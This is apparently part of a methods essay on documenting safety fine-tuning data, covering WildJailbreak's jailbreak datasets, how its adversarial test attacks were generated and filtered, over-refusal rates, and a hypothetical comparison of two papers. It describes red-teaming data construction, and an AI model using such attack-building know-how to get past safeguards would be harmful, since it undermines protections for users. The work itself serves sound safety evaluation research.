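| Needed for | Field | Adequate entry | Inadequate entry |
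|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim | Test and judge | "HarmBench, 159 standard prompts, one greedy answer each, HarmBench classifier: 8 harmful. XSTest: 12 of 250 safe prompts refused" | "ASR of 5% on HarmBench" |
| Every claim | Starting model | "Llama-3.1-8B, base version, no assistant training" | "Llama 3" |
| Every claim | Examples of each kind | "1,000 harmful, 1,000 look-alikes, 8,000 general; equal weight; 2 epochs" | "10% safety data" |
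| Every claim | Generator | "GPT-4o, version of 6 August 2024, run in May 2025; full instructions attached" | "Synthetic responses" |
| Every claim | Filters | "Deleted 412 of 10,412 responses that matched the attached phrases; 390 were refusals" | "We cleaned the data" |
| Every claim | Overlap with tests | "8-gram rule; 6 of 159 test prompts matched; matches removed before training" | "We did not train on the test" |
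| Methods and datasets | Definition of harm | "Labellers' guidelines attached, with 20 borderline requests and their labels" | "13 harm categories" |
| Methods and datasets | Safe responses | "700 refusals with reasons, 300 partial answers; 40 different opening sentences" | "Safe responses" |
| Methods and datasets | Turns | "3 to 6 turns; harmful request last; trained on the last reply only" | "Multi-turn data" |
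| Methods and datasets | Difference between runs | "Only the harmful prompts differ" | "Compared with a standard baseline" |
| Methods and datasets | Repeated training | "Three seeds: 4%, 5% and 7%" | "5%" |
| Optional | Requests already refused | "The starting model refuses 120 of the 1,000 harmful prompts" | "Challenging prompts" |
| Optional | Response length | "Tokens in the responses, for each kind of example" | "Concise responses" |
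| Optional | Test answers | "Every answer and verdict, in the repository" | "Examples in the appendix" |

The middle group matters most for claims that a method or dataset caused an improvement, but some claims about finished models need parts of it too. Any claim about over-refusal should state the type of safe response, and any claim about a gap of less than ten points should state the definition of harm.

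Filling in a form takes work, and readers may ignore the result. Chae and colleagues take this objection from the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argued in 2011 that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform people, cost a lot to produce and crowd out more useful information. Chae and colleagues reply that readers of model documentation are technically capable, unlike most readers of privacy notices. That is a fair answer about readers, but it doesn't reduce the work of filling in the form. The risk of crowding out more useful information is also a good reason to keep the record to one page.

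Software can do some of the writing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, had ten language models draft documentation from research papers alone. The best one filled in about 70% of the fields in a fuller reference document for datasets, and about 79% for models. The drafts were weakest on the fields that papers cover least, such as ethics and maintenance. A draft can't include a filter that the paper never mentioned, so a team would do better to draft the record from its own scripts and logs. Most of the fields for every claim are numbers or settings that the training software has already used. *MetaGAI* also warns that mistakes in generated documentation can spread, and recommends that people check every draft.

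### What existing forms leave out

General formats for documenting data already exist. A datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a set of answers to standard questions about a dataset, from why it was created to who maintains it. A data card is a structured summary of where the data came from, how it was collected, whom it represents and what ethical issues it raises. Croissant is a machine-readable format from MLCommons for describing a dataset's files and fields.

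All three describe a dataset, while a safety result comes from a training run. Even a flawless datasheet for WildJailbreak wouldn't show how many of its examples the main experiment used. That number depends on the run, as do the examples' weights, the replies the model learned to reproduce, and the overlap with a particular test. A team can add these facts to a datasheet or Croissant file, but a general form gives it little reason to think of them.

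The safety card that Chae and colleagues propose for open-weight models is closer to what is needed. It has fields for other models that influenced the training, the share of alignment data that came from them, and the judge used in safety tests. They designed it to fit the EU's Model Documentation Form, which covers the characteristics and origin of training data. But the card has no field for the mix of harmful and harmless examples, the definition of harm, or the number of turns in training conversations. Its options for filtering are "yes", "no" and "partial", so a team that deleted toxic text and a team that deleted refusals would both tick "yes".

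### The record for WildJailbreak

WildJailbreak is among the better-documented safety datasets, so it is a fair test of the form. These entries describe the main experiment in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*:

| Field | Entry | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Test and judge | HarmBench's 159 standard prompts, plus other tests; HarmBench's classifier for harm, GPT-4 for refusals | Two different sizes for one test |
| Starting model | Llama 2 7B, base version | None |
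| Examples of each kind | 50,000 of each of the four safety kinds; about 300,000 general; 2 epochs | Any weights |
| Generator | GPT-4 for plain prompts; GPT-4 and Mixtral-8×7B for disguises; GPT-3.5 for responses | Versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5; most instructions only paraphrased |
| Filters | Removal of near-duplicates, harmless "harmful" prompts and off-topic rewrites; thinning of common openings such as "Imagine" | How many examples each filter removed |
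| Overlap with tests | The HarmBench requests behind the team's own test are absent from the training data | The matching rule |
| Definition of harm | 13 risk categories, with example requests | The table of categories has only 12 |
| Safe responses | Refusals with reasons and alternatives | Any check of the responses |
| Turns | One message and one reply | None |
| Difference between runs | Which kinds of safety data each mix contained | Sizes of the smaller mixes |
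| Repeated training | One result for each mix | Variation between seeds |

The missing category is probably a slip, and anyone with the files can look for it. A bigger problem is that the paper dates the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models it tested but not the ones that wrote its data. In the paper's own adversarial test, results varied by version. The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 43.9% to 61.2% across three dated versions of GPT-3.5, and from 29.5% to 38.6% across four versions of GPT-4.

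The version of GPT-3.5 could especially affect the benign examples. The researchers gave the disguised harmless prompts directly to GPT-3.5 and used its responses. A cautious version would presumably have refused some of these prompts, and the researchers don't mention checking for refusals when they describe how they built the dataset. Any refusals would have gone into the training data as the correct response to a harmless request.

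The test for over-refusal on disguised prompts has 250 prompts according to the main text and 210 according to an appendix. The results show that the experiment used 250. Every refusal rate on this test is a multiple of 0.4%, as it would be with 250 prompts, and 54.4% is impossible with 210 (114 refusals would be 54.3%, and 115 would be 54.8%). But the public version seems to have 210. Ai2, the institute that released the dataset, listed it on Hugging Face with about 2,210 rows, which fits 2,000 harmful test prompts and 210 benign ones. If so, another team that downloads the test would be missing 40 of the original prompts.

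That listing could also mislead someone about the size of the training data. In its announcement, Ai2 reports 262,000 training examples for WildJailbreak, more than a hundred times the number of rows in the listing. A record that labels each count as training or test would prevent the confusion.

For the harmful test prompts, the researchers generated about 12,000 attacks, ran them on the weakest model from each of several families, and kept only those that worked on at least one model. They used 2,000 of these in the test. Because all of these attacks had already succeeded against some model, the ASR is probably higher than it would be on a random selection from the 12,000.

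### Sharing less than the whole dataset

The WildJailbreak researchers acknowledge that their data can cause models to give harmful answers, but they judge that the benefit to safety research far outweighs the added risk. They planned to put the data behind a content warning and limit it to researchers who accept terms of use and give a valid reason for access. Restricting access also prevents people from coming across the harmful text by accident.

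The risk of disclosure comes mostly from the prompts, and most of the record contains none. The borderline requests in the definition of harm are a harder case because they show where the developer sets the boundary between harmful and acceptable requests. An attacker could find that boundary by questioning the model, but a published list would save time. For dangerous subjects such as biological weapons, a developer can reasonably give the list only to outside auditors.

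Commercial secrecy, the reason that Anthropic often gives, is a better argument for withholding the generator's instructions, which can take months to develop. Developers who accept this argument still have several ways to support a claim:

| Measure | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Total counts for each kind of example | The mix, and whether two mixes are similar | What the examples contain, or whether the counts are true |
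| A random sample of examples | The usual type and style of response | Rare faults, or anything about deleted examples |
| Access for outside auditors | Whether the counts are true; overlap with tests, including private ones; deletions, if the developer kept the files | Anything that readers can check for themselves |
| Two models trained alike except for the safety data | The effect of that data on that model | Which property of the data caused the effect, or whether it would occur in another model |

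How much a sample reveals depends on its size. If a fault affects a share *s* of the examples, the probability that a random sample of *n* contains none of them is about

(1 − *s*)ⁿ

If 2% of the data has a fault, a random sample of 50 examples has a 36% chance of containing no faulty ones. With 150 examples, the chance is 5%. The sample has to be random because a developer who picks the examples by hand can leave out the bad ones without making a false statement.

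Chae and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in all documentation developers write about themselves, since developers have a reason to present their models favourably. They suggest outside audits and checks by the sites that host models. Audits best suit the fields about filters and overlap, because an auditor can search private training data for a private test's prompts without publishing either. Readers then have to trust the auditor, which is easier if the developer didn't choose it.

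OpenAI's controlled comparison of refusal training with safe completions is an example of the last measure. The comparison is good evidence for the method, even though Yuan and colleagues published neither dataset. But outsiders can't confirm that everything else was the same, and other companies can't use the result to tell whether their own data is better or worse.

### Two invented papers

Suppose two papers each fine-tune the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with SFT and test it on the same 400 harmful prompts, with the same decoding settings. Paper A reports an ASR of 4% and Paper B reports 9%. Paper A claims that training on its harmful prompts, which volunteers wrote, makes a model safer than training on Paper B's, which a model wrote. Both teams have released their data, models and test answers.

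| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 16 of 400 | 36 of 400 |
| Judge | List of refusal phrases | GPT-4o, with published instructions |
| Harmful examples | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Look-alike benign examples | 100 | 1,000 |
| General examples | 2,900 | 8,000 |
| Benign share of all examples | 60% | 90% |
| Response generator | GPT-4o, told to refuse briefly | The starting model's chat version, told to refuse with reasons |
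| Filter | 380 near-duplicates removed | 500 unsafe responses removed |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 55 of 250 | 15 of 250 |

There are three possible verdicts. The claims are *comparable* if the difference in results can be attributed to the cause Paper A gives. They are *comparable after a stated rerun* if something else could explain the difference but anyone with the published material could test whether it does. They are *not comparable* if missing information or material makes that test impossible.

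Measurement comes first because a mismatch there is often quick to fix. The published gap is 2.9 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the judges differ, and a list of refusal phrases would count an answer as a refusal if it apologises and then explains how to poison the dog. A reader can rescore Paper A's answers with Paper B's judge and instructions in an afternoon. Suppose this finds 20 harmful answers instead of 16.

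The next check is overlap. A search with the 8-gram rule finds that 20 of the 400 test prompts match prompts in Paper A's training data and none match Paper B's. Leaving those 20 out for both models removes no harmful answers from Paper A and one from Paper B:

| Stage | Paper A | Paper B | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 36 of 400 (9.0%) | 2.9 |
| Same judge | 20 of 400 (5.0%) | 36 of 400 (9.0%) | 2.2 |
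| Matching prompts removed | 20 of 380 (5.3%) | 35 of 380 (9.2%) | 2.1 |

The five-point gap has shrunk to about four, which is still slightly more than chance would usually produce. If Paper A claimed only that its finished model gives fewer harmful answers to these prompts, the reader could stop here and judge the claims *comparable*. A fair report of that result would add that Paper A's model refuses 22% of safe XSTest prompts, compared with 6% for Paper B's.

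The claim is about harmful prompts, so the proportions matter. Paper A used 20 harmful examples for every look-alike, and Paper B used one. Paper A's high over-refusal suggests that its model may just be more cautious about everything. Zhang, Loye and colleagues added 100 benign examples to a more extreme mix, which raised the ASR by roughly two to six points. An effect of that size could account for the whole four-point gap.

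The generators also differ, which alone could change the ASR by about eight points, judging by the same study. Here the instructions differ as well, and Paper A's short refusals may have increased its over-refusal. Either difference could as easily hide an advantage of Paper B's prompts as create an apparent one for Paper A's.

The filters explain part of the mismatch. Paper A's record breaks down the 380 deleted near-duplicates by kind, and 300 were look-alikes that the software had mistaken for copies of harmful prompts. The team had collected 400 look-alikes and unintentionally deleted three-quarters of them. Paper B's filter removed unsafe responses and, according to the paper's counts, no refusals, so it is unlikely to have raised the ASR.

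The verdict is *comparable after a stated rerun*. The rerun would go like this:

1. Take 1,000 harmful prompts at random from each paper, leaving out any that match the test.
2. Have one model, with one set of instructions, write a refusal for each prompt and a look-alike with a helpful answer.
3. Add the same 8,000 general examples to both sets.
4. Train the same starting model on each set with three random seeds.
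5. Score all six models with one judge, on the 380 remaining test prompts and on XSTest.

If Paper A's prompts still give a lower ASR without more over-refusal, the claim holds for this model and this mix. If the gap disappears, the original result came from something else in the data.

If Paper B's team had kept its harmful prompts private, nobody outside the team could do the rerun, and the verdict would be *not comparable*. The team could change that by training the two sets of models itself and publishing the results, or by letting an auditor do it. Naming the generator or counting the examples more precisely wouldn't be enough, because readers would know how the papers differ but not what effect the difference has.

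### A study with a fixed mix

Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, used much the same design as this rerun. They tested whether a model learns more from adversarial prompts that differ in the internal activity they cause than from prompts picked at random. They collected 1,494 prompts from 32 published attacks and fine-tuned a Mistral model on 50 to 100 of them at a time.

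To select varied prompts, they represented the model's activity on each prompt *i* as a list of 25 numbers, *z*ᵢ. They then added prompts one by one, each time choosing the prompt with the largest value of

min ‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖, over all prompts *j* already chosen

This is the distance from the candidate to the nearest prompt in the set, so the method avoids prompts that the model processes in nearly the same way.

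The rest of the data followed the same rules in every run. There were two benign examples for each harmful one, drawn at random from the harmless prompts in SafeRLHF. The response to every harmful prompt was one of 20 refusals, picked at random, and the paper prints all 20. Any difference between selected and random prompts therefore can't come from the ratio or from the style of refusal. The team tested each model on two sets of 2,000 adversarial prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. These are the numbers of explicit refusals on the WildJailbreak test:

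| Harmful examples | Selected prompts | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 |
| 60 | 388 | 376 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 |

A fixed mix matters because, in these results, going from 50 to 60 harmful examples added about 250 refusals, while careful selection added at most 37. If one team had trained on 50 selected prompts and another on 60 random ones, the random prompts would have appeared better by 235 refusals.

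The advantage of selection is small. The largest gap, 37 refusals out of 2,000, is only about 1.4 standard errors. Selection did better at all six sizes on both tests, which is stronger evidence than any single gap. But the 12 comparisons reuse the same test prompts and overlapping training data. Repeating each run with several random draws would show how much of the advantage is luck.

Even this careful description is inconsistent. The benign part of the data is fixed according to the main text, but an appendix gives a fixed ratio of 2:1, which would mean that the benign examples double from 100 to 200 as the harmful ones go from 50 to 100. Selected and random prompts at the same size remain comparable either way. But the rise in refusals between sizes could reflect more harmful data alone or more data of both kinds, and a line listing both counts for each run would show which kinds increased.

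A controlled mix also isn't necessarily a good one to copy. The 20 stock refusals suit an experiment because they are identical across runs. But in Kim and Kim's experiments, such refusals led to more over-refusal than reasons did, and Kang and colleagues' safety results don't measure over-refusal.
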